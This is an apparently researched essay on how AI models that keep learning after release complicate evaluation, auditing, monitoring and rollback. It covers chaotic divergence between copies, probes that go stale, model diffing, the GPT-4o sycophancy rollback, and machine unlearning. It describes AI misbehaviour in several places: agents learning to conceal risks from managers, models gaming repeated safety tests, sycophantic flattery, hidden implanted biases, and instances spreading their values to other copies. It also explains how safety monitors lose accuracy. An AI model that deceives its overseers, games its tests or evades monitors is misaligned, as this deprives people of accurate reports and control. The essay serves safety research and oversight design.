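A monitor assumes that copies in similar states, given similar experiences, will end up behaving similarly. Chaotic systems violate this assumption. A small initial difference *d*₀ between two of them grows roughly as

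*d*(*t*) = *d*₀e^(λ*t*),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. If the difference doubles with every session, one part in a million becomes a difference of the same size as the quantity itself after 20 sessions. Measuring the initial state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten sessions. Weather forecasters face this limit even though they know the equations well.

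Copies of a learning model would have many small differences that learning could amplify. For example, rounding on a busy server can change one token, and the copy may then learn from that token. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider chaos plausible for all three kinds of learning and note that randomness in the updates does not rule it out.

In the one-weight model described earlier, the learning rate determines whether two copies converge or diverge. Suppose copies with weights of 1.1 and 0.9 repeatedly receive the same example, with *x* = 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies the gap between them by 0.9, so they move closer together. At a learning rate of 2.5, each update multiplies the gap by −1.5, so they move further apart.

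A rule that always shrinks such gaps is called contractive, and Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend that developers look for rules of this kind. Copies with different users would still differ under a contractive rule. For example, if one copy always trains towards a target of 2 and the other towards 0, they will end at 2 and 0. But an evaluator who knew what each copy had learned from could predict both results.

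Sandboxes have a separate weakness, which is that a system may have several stable end points. Dynamical systems theory calls them attractors. Each has a basin, the set of starting points from which the system moves towards it. Suppose a weight *w* changes by the rule

*w* ← *w* + 0.1(*w* − *w*³).

*w* rises towards 1 from any starting value between 0 and 1, and falls towards −1 from any value between 0 and −1. Suppose that a copy near 1 corrects its user's mistakes and a copy near −1 agrees with them. If all the simulated users happened to push *w* slightly above zero, every history in the sandbox would end with a copy that corrects mistakes. After release, a user who preferred agreement could push *w* below zero, and it would then fall towards −1 without further pushing. The user's approval might then make it harder for the copy to move away from −1.

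Chaos and multiple attractors can occur separately or together, and both are much easier to demonstrate than to rule out. One pair of histories that start almost identically and diverge exponentially is enough to demonstrate chaos, and one history that ends somewhere new reveals another attractor. But however many tested histories end well, an untested one could still end badly. An attacker can search for histories that end badly, and the copy may stay in its new state long after the attack has ended.

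Pacchiardi and colleagues answer that nobody knows how common or severe these problems are, so evaluators should start measuring them, which they could do now with assistants that learn through context and stored memory. Developers could use the results to choose better designs, such as one that stops a copy from accumulating more experience than monitors can reliably handle, or one that pauses or reverses learning when a forecast becomes unreliable.

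A system that seeks novelty will reach states that evaluators would otherwise miss, but it also becomes more sensitive to small differences. A system that acts to minimise surprise is more stable, but it may settle into a state that is hard to leave.

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that every general-purpose learning system may have these problems, whatever its design, and say that only evidence could settle the question. That is a good argument for the research, but it gives little guidance to a company that wants to release such a system before that evidence exists. The driving planner's final score depended on the order of its training, which shows that the training path can greatly affect the result, though it is not evidence of chaos or of separate attractors. Adopting these designs would also be voluntary, and Pacchiardi and colleagues expect that some developers will need more than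 market pressure and concern for their reputation to do so.

### The difficulty of simulating months of work

A sandbox gives useful estimates only if its histories resemble real ones. Evaluators can already test models with fixed weights very widely. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* mentions Petri, which automatically puts a model through thousands of scenarios. An agent that has been working for months is harder to imitate because it has accumulated a lot of experience, which may affect how it handles each scenario.

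The post cites an argument by Alex Mallen, who writes on AI safety, that evaluators may be able to generate a synthetic memory as large as a real one but would find it harder to reproduce the chains of cause and effect in a real memory. For example, an agent might advise a company in March to change suppliers. In May a delivery arrives late, and the manager blames the agent. In June the agent leaves a similar risk out of its report, the manager is pleased, and the agent learns to do this again. A collection of invented documents could include all these events without the connection that taught the agent to conceal such risks.

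A sandbox with reacting users is meant to create such connections, and would do so more faithfully than a memory written in advance. But a language model would have to play the manager, the supplier and everyone else, and it might be more patient or more predictable than the people it plays. The simulation can run through a year in a few days only because it also invents the outcomes, and nobody can check them against a real year before release. If the simulated managers never reward concealment, the 3,000 histories won't show how often real managers do.

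Evaluators could avoid simulation by testing copies at regular intervals after release, but the forum post says this would probably take a lot of resources. Companies might instead test only fresh copies and hope that the results still hold after the copies learn. The post expresses cautious optimism about this approach for systems that learn in readable text and can change only to a limited extent, but it places less reliance on such tests for other systems. This distinction seems right, since an evaluator can read a text memory and remove it if the agent's behaviour has moved too far from what the tests found.

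### When copies learn from the tests

Repeated testing creates its own problem if the copies learn from the tests. A copy that trains on everything it reads will train on the test questions, and one that learns from reactions may treat a grader's response as a reward. Barez and Chan both warn that a model could learn to pass the evaluation without becoming any safer. Suppose evaluators send the same 500 harmful requests every week and the copy learns to refuse only those. Its score will improve, but its responses to other harmful requests will stay the same or get worse.

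Suspending learning during the test, as in Pacchiardi and colleagues' sandbox, prevents the instance from learning directly from the test. Evaluators could also save a copy of the instance's state, test the copy, and then delete it, so that the original is never exposed to the questions. Models that use test-time training rely on temporary weight changes to process a long text, so switching those changes off would mean testing a weaker system than the one people use. Evaluators should let these models learn during each trial and restore their earlier weights afterwards.

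Test conversations might still enter a stored memory, or a log that the company later uses for training. The developer can also fit a model to a test without training on it, by trying variations of an update until one passes. If each of 20 variations of a harmful update has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping some questions secret and replacing them regularly. One open problem Chan lists is how to design tests that are cheap enough to run often and don't encourage models to overfit or to behave well only during tests.

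### What an initial test still establishes

Bad results stay useful longer than good ones. If testers find before release that a model helps people write malware, every copy will start with that fault unless the developer corrects it, and at that point one correction covers them all. After the copies diverge, a correction designed for the original weights might not work on all of them. A good result applies in full only until a copy starts learning. If the weight changes are erased at the end of each session, the result applies again at the start of the next session.

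Testers can also learn about future copies by changing the model themselves. They already test versions they have fine-tuned and versions that have not yet had safety training. Some argue that mapping possible trajectories is therefore nothing new. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that current practice ignores information about the particular deployment, such as who will use the system and for what. But a deliberately altered version is useful as a bad case. If a version trained to refuse nothing still can't write a working exploit, a released copy won't be able to write one merely because its refusals have eroded. It would first have to acquire the skill, as CodeBot does from the security researchers. This assumes the testers tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do.

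The initial result is most useful later as a standard for comparison. If the copy and the original checkpoint each respond consistently to any given request, then

failure rate now ≤ failure rate at release + share of requests on which the response has changed.

Suppose the initial test puts the checkpoint's failure rate below 0.1%. An evaluator then gives a learned copy 150 requests of the same kind, and the copy makes the same decision as the checkpoint on every one. By the rule of three, the share of changed decisions is below 2%, so the copy's failure rate is below 2.1%. Each of the two bounds holds with 95% confidence, and both hold together with at least 90% confidence. A developer could use the same comparison to measure drift and run a full new test when it exceeds a set limit. The comparison takes only 150 trials for this copy, while a bound of 0.1% would take 3,000. For a million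 copies, that is still 150 million trials, and someone would need access to every copy.

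## How can auditors examine copies that have diverged?

Auditors try to establish why a system behaves as it does. They use tests, which measure how a model responds to chosen inputs, but they also examine the model's internal activity, the records of what it learned and did, and the decisions of the people who run it. They often start with one harmful action to explain.

As long as all copies share the same weights, one audit covers every copy. The audit may produce documentation of the model's training and abilities, a map of its internal features, and monitors that engineers can run while the model is in use. Any of these can stop applying to a copy once that copy learns.

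### What goes out of date

Documentation such as a model card leaves out whatever a copy has learned since release. Monitors such as probes can also become outdated, but this is harder to notice. A probe takes a model's activations, the vector of numbers that represents the input at a given layer, and predicts a property such as whether a request is harmful. Suppose the vector has two numbers, and harmful requests produce (1, 0) while harmless ones produce (−1, 0). A probe that uses only the first number separates them perfectly. If an update changes these vectors to (0, 1) and (0, −1), the probe gets zero for both kinds of request, although the model still distinguishes them as well as before. A new probe that used the second number would separate them again.

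Probes often perform worse after a model is fine-tuned, according to *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026). Duan trained probes on two open models with about 2 and 7 billion weights, changed the models but not the probes, and tested the probes again. Duan measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Storing the weights in fewer bits did little harm. Training an adapter lowered the AUC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the type of adapter. In about 14% of cases the AUC ended up below 0.7, which Duan counted as unusable.

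Auditors may be able to repair such a probe without labelled examples. Duan ran the same prompts through the original and changed models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 stale cases in a further trial, although regaining half the lost AUC or rising above 0.7 was enough for a case to count as repaired. Each changed model needs its own map, so a million diverged copies would need at least a million maps.

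Some probes still work after a model has changed a lot. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes trained on base models also work on reasoning models distilled from them. Auditors therefore have to test an old probe on each copy rather than assume that it works or that it has failed.

Feature maps can also become less reliable as a model changes. Researchers often make them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into a dictionary of features, few of which are active at once. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) studied models trained repeatedly on their own output. The original dictionaries fitted each later generation worse, especially in the deeper layers. Retraining the dictionaries mostly restored the fit, but in one family of models, the few most informative features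 still predicted known properties less well than before. An auditor could therefore have a dictionary that fits a model's activations but whose labels are no longer reliable.

### Copying the instance

The most direct method is to pause the instance in question, copy its exact state, and examine the copy. Auditors can then rerun the incident as they would with a frozen model, on a hundred machines at once if necessary, and record the activations at every layer. They can also leave learning on in the copy to see how the instance would have continued to change.

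Auditors can replay a diverged instance only if the operator has saved its current weights, along with the context, stored memory, settings and software details needed to replay a frozen model. To resume the instance's learning, they also need any information the update rule was carrying forward, such as the running total of surprise in Titans or the gradients that Hope has accumulated but not yet applied. They need a log of tool responses too, because they cannot copy the outside world. For example, a bank may report a different balance in June than it did in May.

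Auditors also need the agent's state from the time of the action they are investigating. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's records on Monday, the customer complains, and investigators pause the agent on Thursday. If the agent learns from complaints, it may no longer do what it did on Monday. An operator could preserve the earlier state by saving it automatically before any action that is hard to undo.

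Auditors who have a copy's exact state still have to interpret billions of numbers. If they have already studied the released checkpoint, they can save work by focusing on what has changed since.

### Checking whether safety mechanisms survive

Barez proposes "differential interpretability", in which researchers would identify the internal mechanisms that make a model refuse harmful requests, then check after each update whether they are still there. If 50 features produce refusals, software could check those 50 after every batch of updates, whereas behavioural tests have to sample from an enormous range of inputs. Barez also argues that a mechanism could weaken before behaviour visibly changes, so these checks could give an early warning.

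When he wrote in January 2026, no mature method for this existed. Researchers have since worked on some of the parts. *From Weights to Features* (2026) measures how far a feature has drifted during continual learning as the average, over a set of inputs *x*, of

|*f*(*x*; θ) − *f*(*x*; θ₀)|,

where *f* is the feature's activity, θ₀ the original weights and θ the current ones. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses the original model's dictionary to find which features fine-tuning disrupts in a model with 1 billion weights. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) runs the same 115 neutral prompts at every training checkpoint and tries to predict emergent misalignment from changes in the activations.

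Like behavioural tests, these checks need to compare each version with the released checkpoint, not only with the version before it. If each update lowered a refusal feature's activity by 0.1% of its original value, no single update would trigger an alarm set for a 1% drop, but 500 updates would halve the activity.

A feature can appear to weaken only because the dictionary no longer fits the model, and it can survive even when the behaviour disappears. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that new probes could separate harmful from benign inputs about as well after fine-tuning as before. But a model that recognises a harmful request may still answer it. In Duan's trials, probes related to refusal rarely became much worse, even though some updates deliberately retrained refusal behaviour.

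Auditors can test whether a feature affects behaviour by intervening on it. For example, they can suppress a feature and see whether refusals fall, or amplify it and see whether refusals return. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which compares the features of two models, tested its candidate features this way. In most of its trials, only the top-ranked feature caused the new behaviour, so an untested list of changed features could easily mislead an auditor.

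### Reading the difference between two versions

Differential interpretability would miss a change in a mechanism that nobody thought to monitor, whereas model diffing looks for differences between two versions without choosing the mechanism in advance. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) introduced the Activation Difference Lens. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts, subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at a middle layer, and averaged the results. They translated this average difference into related tokens. They also added a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model was writing, which exaggerated whatever training had changed. With this addition, a model trained on false facts about baking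 responded to a request for a joke with text about cake.

An AI agent given these results identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of 33 test models. An agent that could only chat with the two versions did so for 39%, even though it could ask 50 questions and the first agent could ask only five.

The method worked because the training data was narrow. Minder and colleagues suggest that when every example concerns the same subject, a model learns to represent that subject all the time. Adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents greatly weakened the traces. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the topic and little else. Broad training like that used for chat assistants left little or no trace. A copy that had learned for months from one person's emails, code and questions would probably resemble the cases with mixed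 or broad training, which are harder to examine.

A newer method works better with mixed data. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare the scores that two versions of a model give to every possible next token. At each position in a set of texts, they record the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then count how often each token recurs. This outperformed the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture they tried, up to two unrelated documents for each training document. In a model that other researchers had trained to have 52 biases and to hide them, the method found tokens related to at least a third of the biases.

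What auditors find depends on which texts they use. Kocher and colleagues found signs of one of the 52 biases, which concerned colour words in Spanish, only when they used Spanish or multilingual text. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), two methods missed a model's hidden assumption that its user was a woman, because the assumption rarely showed in answers to 1,000 ordinary prompts. Both methods instead reported shorter and poorer answers, which were a real side effect of the training. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), Pope, Thibodeau and Balaji use software to propose differences between two models' answers and test each one statistically. The tests guard against invented differences, but the method cannot find a difference that none of the prompts brings out.

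Comparing saved states a day apart, rather than a year apart, might make the differences easier to interpret, since one day's work is usually less varied than a year's. But Minder and colleagues found weaker traces when they used fewer training examples, and a day provides few. Someone would have to test both intervals on real copies to find out which effect matters more.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

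Models usually give unreliable answers when asked what they have learned, although asking would be a simpler way to examine a copy. To improve these answers, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made 4,760 altered versions of a model, each of which brought up a particular topic when a message began with a secret code. They then trained a single adapter on 4,660 of these versions. Adding the adapter to an altered model was supposed to make the model name its topic when asked what topic it had been trained on.

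Without the secret code, answers from one 4-billion-weight model averaged 4.76 out of 5 on the 100 versions held back for testing. Guesses based on 20 ordinary questions averaged 1.38. The adapter used for these answers scored only 1.25 on versions trained on news stories, where an adapter trained for news scored 4.22. In a separate test, the method recovered none of the 100 secret codes, so an auditor might learn that a copy has a hidden behaviour without learning what triggers it.

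Training an adapter on more varied models helps. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of altered versions of a 70-billion-weight model, with many kinds of behaviour, and tested their adapter on 56 models that other researchers had trained to hide a worrying behaviour. An AI investigator with the adapter included the right behaviour among its ten guesses 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The adapter also got the model with 52 biases to report 16 of them, up from two, but the model never mentioned the aim behind them all, which was to get high scores from the system that rated its answers.

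This approach suits a large fleet because one adapter works on many descendants of the same checkpoint, and applying it takes much less compute than training it. Its main weakness is false alarms. Shenoy and colleagues report that models often claim to have behaviours that they lack but that appeared in the adapter's training.

Of the models in these experiments, the one with 52 biases is most like a copy that has learned many different things, but researchers implanted those biases deliberately. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines changes that nobody implanted. None of these studies tested its method on a copy that had changed in small steps over months of ordinary use. For now, auditors can use such tools to choose what to investigate, but when a tool finds no change, that is weak evidence that the copy has not changed.

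### Finding the cause of an incident

Suppose an accounting agent learns through its own adapter. On day 90, it receives a forged supplier email with new bank details and an urgent request for payment. The agent pays without checking with the supplier. Auditors want to know whether the cause was the original training, what the agent learned later, or the email.

The auditors give the same email, context, notes and tool responses to the released checkpoint, the agent as it was on day 90, and two saved states in between. They run each version 200 times with learning switched off, then repeat the experiment without the sentence about urgency. The invented results below show how often each version pays without checking.

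| Weights | Email as received | Email without the urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Released checkpoint | 2% | 0% |
| Day 30 | 3% | 0% |
| Day 60 | 41% | 1% |
| Day 90 | 44% | 1% |

If the released checkpoint had also paid 44% of the time, the auditors would suspect the original training, and every other copy would be at risk. Here the rate rises between days 30 and 60, so later learning mattered. But the agent almost always checks when the email doesn't say that payment is urgent. The payment depended on both the learning and the wording, so it makes little sense to split the blame between them by percentage. Barez gives this kind of interaction as one reason continual learning makes incidents harder to attribute.

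The agent's notes may also have contributed, but they were not enough by themselves, since the released checkpoint had the same notes in this experiment and rarely paid. The auditors can check whether the notes contributed by running the day-90 weights without them.

If the operator saved the weights every day, the auditors can find the decisive update by testing the state halfway between days 30 and 60, then halfway through whichever half contains the rise, and so on. Five tests are enough if the behaviour changed once and stayed changed. Suppose the rise came between days 46 and 47, when the agent learned from a dozen messages in which its manager complained about late payments. The auditors then repeat the update from the day-46 state without those messages. If the agent still checks before paying, the messages were probably necessary for the change. The auditors should repeat the update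 with several random seeds, in case chance made the difference.

None of this fully rules out the original training as a cause, because the released checkpoint may have been unusually quick to learn haste from a few complaints. Auditors could test this by training a different checkpoint on the same messages. If that checkpoint also stopped checking, they would have more reason to blame the messages or the update rule, which may have rewarded whatever pleased the manager.

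### Which copies to audit

After an incident, auditors should examine some copies that have not caused harm as well as the one that did. Examining other accounting agents whose managers complained about delays would show whether the same experience usually leads to the same fault. In a routine audit, auditors can use a random sample to estimate how common a problem is, within the limits that apply to testing any fleet. Auditors should draw the sample themselves, because a developer could choose copies it expects to do well.

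A random sample will probably miss rare but dangerous copies, so auditors can add copies that can move money or run commands, copies that have caused complaints, and copies whose decisions differ most from the checkpoint's. The size of the delta is a poor guide to which copies are dangerous, because a tiny change in weights can remove a model's refusals. Duan had some success in predicting which probes an update would damage. When auditors could recheck only 30% of the cases, choosing them by these predictions found as many as 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler methods did.

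Screening every copy automatically would produce many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of a million copies are dangerous, and a tool flags 90% of them along with 5% of the rest. It would flag 900 dangerous copies and 49,950 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged copies would be dangerous. Auditors would need a more precise second test before they examined anyone's copy in detail.

### Private data in the weights

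A detailed examination of a copy can expose its user's private information. An adapter trained on someone's letters, medical questions and work may contain some of that information, and nobody can black out a name in the weights as they could in a log. The tools that help auditors could also extract it. Minder and colleagues made models write text resembling the models' training data. The news adapter from Goel and colleagues summarised stories from the weight changes that training on those stories had caused, and a similar adapter might summarise a user's private affairs.

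Auditors could begin with methods that reveal less about the user. They might send a fixed set of public prompts to the copy where it runs and receive only the number of decisions that had changed, though these prompts may miss behaviour that depends on the user's own language, work or contacts. Auditors would copy the full state only after a serious incident or a worrying result, keep it on secured machines, and delete it afterwards.

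Auditors also cannot rely on an old probe to keep personal information out of their reports. In Duan's trials, probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cases. Auditors would need to check these probes on each copy first.

Consent solves only part of the problem. If auditors examine only the copies of users who consent, they may miss those whose users have something to hide, including users who deliberately trained their copy to misbehave. A user also cannot consent on behalf of the colleagues, patients or relatives whose messages the copy learned from. Barez says auditors will need continuing access to a learning system's training data, updates and current weights, which for a personal assistant would include records of much of its user's life.

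## What does a rollback recover, and what does it lose?

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI still had the previous weights, and everyone was using the same faulty version, so reversing the change took about a day. If each copy had been learning separately, the company would also have had to decide how much of each copy's learning to discard.

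### How OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including ways to make better use of user feedback, stored memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially judged that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

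OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions. Measuring approval is a poor way to catch a model that flatters people. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

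Staff monitored the update over the weekend. Late on Sunday they changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday they began rolling back to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

Identical weights made the fault easier to detect and correct. Complaints from different users were evidence about the same fault, one change to the system prompt reached everyone, and restoring the previous version erased no copy's learning. OpenAI didn't need to understand the cause before rolling back the update, and four days after the rollback began it still called its explanation an early assessment. The rollback also removed the update's improvements, but OpenAI could try them again in a later version.

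### Updates lost to late detection

Suppose instead that a copy keeps updating its own weights. Update 40 introduces a fault, and someone notices it at update 100. Restoring the weights from just after update 39 discards 61 updates, of which 60 may have been useful. Even a quick response can come many updates late. At the pace of Cursor's Composer model, one update every five hours, the three days between the GPT-4o release and the start of the rollback would have allowed about 14 updates.

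The operator can't simply add the 60 useful updates back, because each update reflects all the updates before it, as Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). In the one-weight model described earlier, a copy at *w* = 1 that learns from *x* = 1 with the target 2 raises its weight by 0.1. If a bad example has first lowered the weight to 0.9, the same useful example raises it by 0.11. Cancelling only the bad update afterwards would leave the weight at 1.11, instead of the 1.1 it would have reached without the bad example.

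Another option is to restore the state after update 39 and repeat the later learning from saved records. But those records include people's reactions to the faulty copy. If the fault was leaving risks out of reports, the manager's comments on the next 60 reports are about text the restored copy might never have written. Reinforcement learning of the kind Cursor uses needs reactions to the current weights' output. Plain facts, such as a client's new address, are easier to teach again.

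The restored copy may also learn the same fault again. OpenAI could remove the faulty version and change how it trained the next one, but a copy that became hasty because its manager complained about late payments will still have the same manager after the rollback. The operator therefore has to change the update rule, or what the copy learns from, as well as restore the weights. It must also check the copy's notes, because a restored copy that reads notes from the faulty period may act on them.

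If nobody knows when the fault entered, the operator must either discard more learning or risk keeping the fault. Suppose auditors have narrowed the entry point to 20 equally likely updates, 31 to 50, and the operator has saved the state after each one.

| State restored | Updates discarded | Chance that the fault remains |
|---|---|---|
| After update 30 | 70 | 0% |
| After update 35 | 65 | 25% |
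| After update 40 | 60 | 50% |
| After update 45 | 55 | 75% |
| After update 50 | 50 | 100% |

Each additional update rolled back loses that update's learning and lowers the chance of keeping the fault by five percentage points. If keeping the fault would be worse than losing 20 updates, the operator should therefore go back to update 30. Stopping partway, such as at update 40, is never the best choice in this example. Finding the cause can save a lot of learning, because without any clue to when the fault entered, the operator would by the same reasoning return a copy with a serious fault to the released checkpoint and lose all 100 updates.

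Some faults develop gradually. In one of the self-training experiments described earlier, safety declined over 200 steps, so any saved state late enough to keep most of the learning would also keep much of the decline.

### Faults that spread between copies

Copies that learn from one another are harder to roll back. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that agents which learn on the job will share stored memories or even weight updates, because communicating only through their contexts would be inefficient. Some agents already share text; for example, several Claude Code agents working on one task can use the same file of instructions.

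Suppose 1,000 copies pool what they learn every day, and a fault from one of them enters the pool on day 40. By day 100, every copy has built 60 days of learning on that fault. Restoring only the copy where it began would leave the fault in the other 999, which could pass it back at the next exchange. To be safe, the operator would have to restore all 1,000 copies to day 39, so 999 users would lose two months of learning because of a fault that began in someone else's copy.

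Averaging the weight changes from many copies would dilute a fault in one of them. If one copy's weight is too high by 1, averaging it with 999 correct ones leaves an error of 0.001. Averaging gives less protection when many copies have the same fault. If copies share text instead, a harmful note reaches every copy intact, but people can search for the note and delete it.

Some faults may be especially likely to spread. The forum post cites Alex Mallen's argument that an AI instance seeking long-term influence has a motive to pass its values on to future instances. Some chatbot personas have already persuaded users to share "seed prompts" that would make the same persona appear in other people's chats. Copies with a shared memory could pass on such text directly, without relying on users to share it.

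Finding every affected copy requires records that a company may not keep. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez suggests requiring detailed logs of what a model learned in deployment. If copies pool their learning, the logs would also have to show where each contribution came from and which copies received it.

A rollback also doesn't remove what the faulty copy has already written. Its code may be running in a customer's product, and its reports may have influenced decisions. Its text can also affect later models, since OpenAI trains new versions partly on example responses written by existing models. An answer from the sycophantic GPT-4o could in principle have become a training example after that version was rolled back, though OpenAI does not report that this happened. A company can reduce the risk by labelling each output with the version that produced it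 and excluding the faulty version's outputs from later training. It can't label or exclude text that its users have already published elsewhere.

### Removing one influence and keeping the rest

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training data without discarding everything learned since. Early work was a response to privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their data. Let *D* be all the training data and *F* the part to forget. The standard of success is a model trained from the start on *D* without *F*. Training involves chance, so the definition compares probabilities. If *U* is the model after unlearning and *A* is one retrained without *F*, then for every set *R* of possible weights,

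Pr[*U* ∈ *R*] ≤ e^ε Pr[*A* ∈ *R*] + δ,

and the same must hold with *U* and *A* exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero, the two procedures produce any given weights with the same probability. Small values mean that it is hard to tell from the weights which procedure produced them.

Meeting this standard may not remove the fault. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) distinguish untraining, which removes the influence of particular examples, from unlearning, which removes the whole behaviour that the examples represent. If other conversations had also taught the accounting agent described earlier to be hasty, it would remain hasty even after perfect untraining of the complaints about late payments. To stop the behaviour, the operator would have to remove all of its sources or train the agent to check before paying.

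Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) to reduce the computation needed for exact removal. The developer divides the data into shards, perhaps 20, and trains a separate model on each. The models exchange nothing during training, and a vote among their outputs decides each answer. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves the weights before each new slice. To remove a record, the developer loads the weights saved just before its slice was added and retrains that model from there without the record. The other 19 models don't need retraining because they never used the record.

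With *S* shards and *R* slices, removing a record can be up to (*R* + 1)*S*/2 times faster than retraining everything. For 20 shards and 50 slices, that is 510 times faster, but only for a single request whose record is in the last slice. Several requests usually affect several shards, so the measured speedups were much smaller. Removing eight shopping records was 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and removing 18 house-number images was 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases.

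The method did worse on ImageNet, a harder image collection. It was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points because a model trained on only one shard may have too little data to learn a hard task. Starting from models already trained on other data reduced the drop to about two points. The method also requires extra storage for the saved states, and the developer has to set it up before training begins.

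Copies that learn separately resemble SISA's isolated models. A company could remove one conversation from a user's adapter by loading the last state saved before that conversation and retraining only that adapter. Pooling what the copies learn would end this isolation, because one conversation could then influence every copy. But without pooling, each copy can learn from only one user's data.

Exact removal works only on data that someone has identified. In the experiments in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, manipulated examples made up 1% of the training data. Retraining without the 80% of them that had been identified was not enough to remove the harm. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that retraining is no longer the gold standard in such cases, because unidentified bad data may still be in the training set. An approximate method, Selective Synaptic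 Dampening, removed one kind of attack when only 10% of the manipulated examples were identified.

### How reliable approximate unlearning is

Approximate methods change the finished model instead of retraining it. The simplest, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights to increase the loss on the data to be forgotten. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2025) concluded that such methods currently offer limited benefit over retraining. *MUBox* (2025) found that success depended heavily on the type of attack. One method preserved an image classifier's accuracy when unlearning 2,500 mislabelled images, but not when unlearning 5,000.

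*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) reports a more recent and more encouraging result, from tests of nine text-summarisation models on six datasets. Researchers identified poisoned training examples, then used gradient ascent to unlearn them. This recovered 85.3% of the models' original behaviour and took minutes per round, compared with hours for retraining. The method needs access to the fine-tuning data, and summarisation is a narrow task, so a general assistant with months of mixed experience would probably be harder to repair.

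Many so-called unlearning methods suppress information in a model's output without removing it from the model. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) cites studies in which paraphrasing the questions, fine-tuning the model a little further, or storing its weights in fewer bits brought back supposedly forgotten information. The paper also points out that a blanket refusal can score well on common tests of forgetting, even though a model retrained without the data might not refuse at all.

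This weakness matters more for a copy that keeps learning, because its ordinary updates are further fine-tuning and might accidentally bring the fault back. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) traces the problem to changes in the dominant components of a model's internal representations, which further training easily reverses. Its own method targets minor components and allowed less knowledge to return. Even so, an operator that uses unlearning to remove a fault should repeat the test after the copy has learned for a while.

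### Sending one fix to copies that differ

When copies differ, the same repair can affect them differently. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on four datasets in sequence, one of which taught refusals. They varied only the position of the refusal training, then used the same procedure to unlearn the refusals. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, unlearning by gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of refusing by 14.9 when the refusal training had come first and by 2.9 when it had come last. The effect on mathematics accuracy also varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order.

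The one-weight model shows how this can happen. If two copies start with weights of 1.1 and 0.9, and we apply gradient ascent to both on the same example with *x* = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the gap between them by 1.1. After ten steps, the gap has grown from 0.2 to about 0.52. Yu and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models with many weights. Ordinary gradient descent towards a shared target would shrink the gap, as in the earlier example. Teaching every copy the same good response may therefore give more consistent results than training each copy away from a bad one, although a large network may not behave like this simple model.

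Refusals were generally slowest to unlearn when the model had learned them last. If the same is true of faults in deployed copies, a recent fault would be slow to unlearn, but rolling it back would discard few later updates. Rolling back an old fault would discard many more, so unlearning might work better. Yu and colleagues studied whole stages of training, so this may not hold for single updates. They also studied only unlearning methods that use no data except the data to be forgotten.

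A developer with diverged copies could still send everyone a new system prompt, as OpenAI did that Sunday, but the copies might respond to it differently. It could send everyone a new checkpoint, which would erase what each copy had learned. Or it could train each copy on the same corrective examples, which would keep more of that learning but produce a different result in every copy. Extra safety training worked well in one of the earlier repair experiments but barely helped in another. The developer would need to test each copy separately, both for the fault and for any damage the fix did to useful skills.

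The amount of computing may be manageable. If fixing and testing a copy takes two minutes on one processor, 1,000 processors could get through a million copies in about 33 hours, not much longer than the GPT-4o rollback took. The copies on which the fix fails would be a bigger problem. At a 1% failure rate, there would be 10,000 of them, possibly failing for different reasons. The developer could return those copies to the released checkpoint with a standard fix applied, but they would lose everything they had learned since release.

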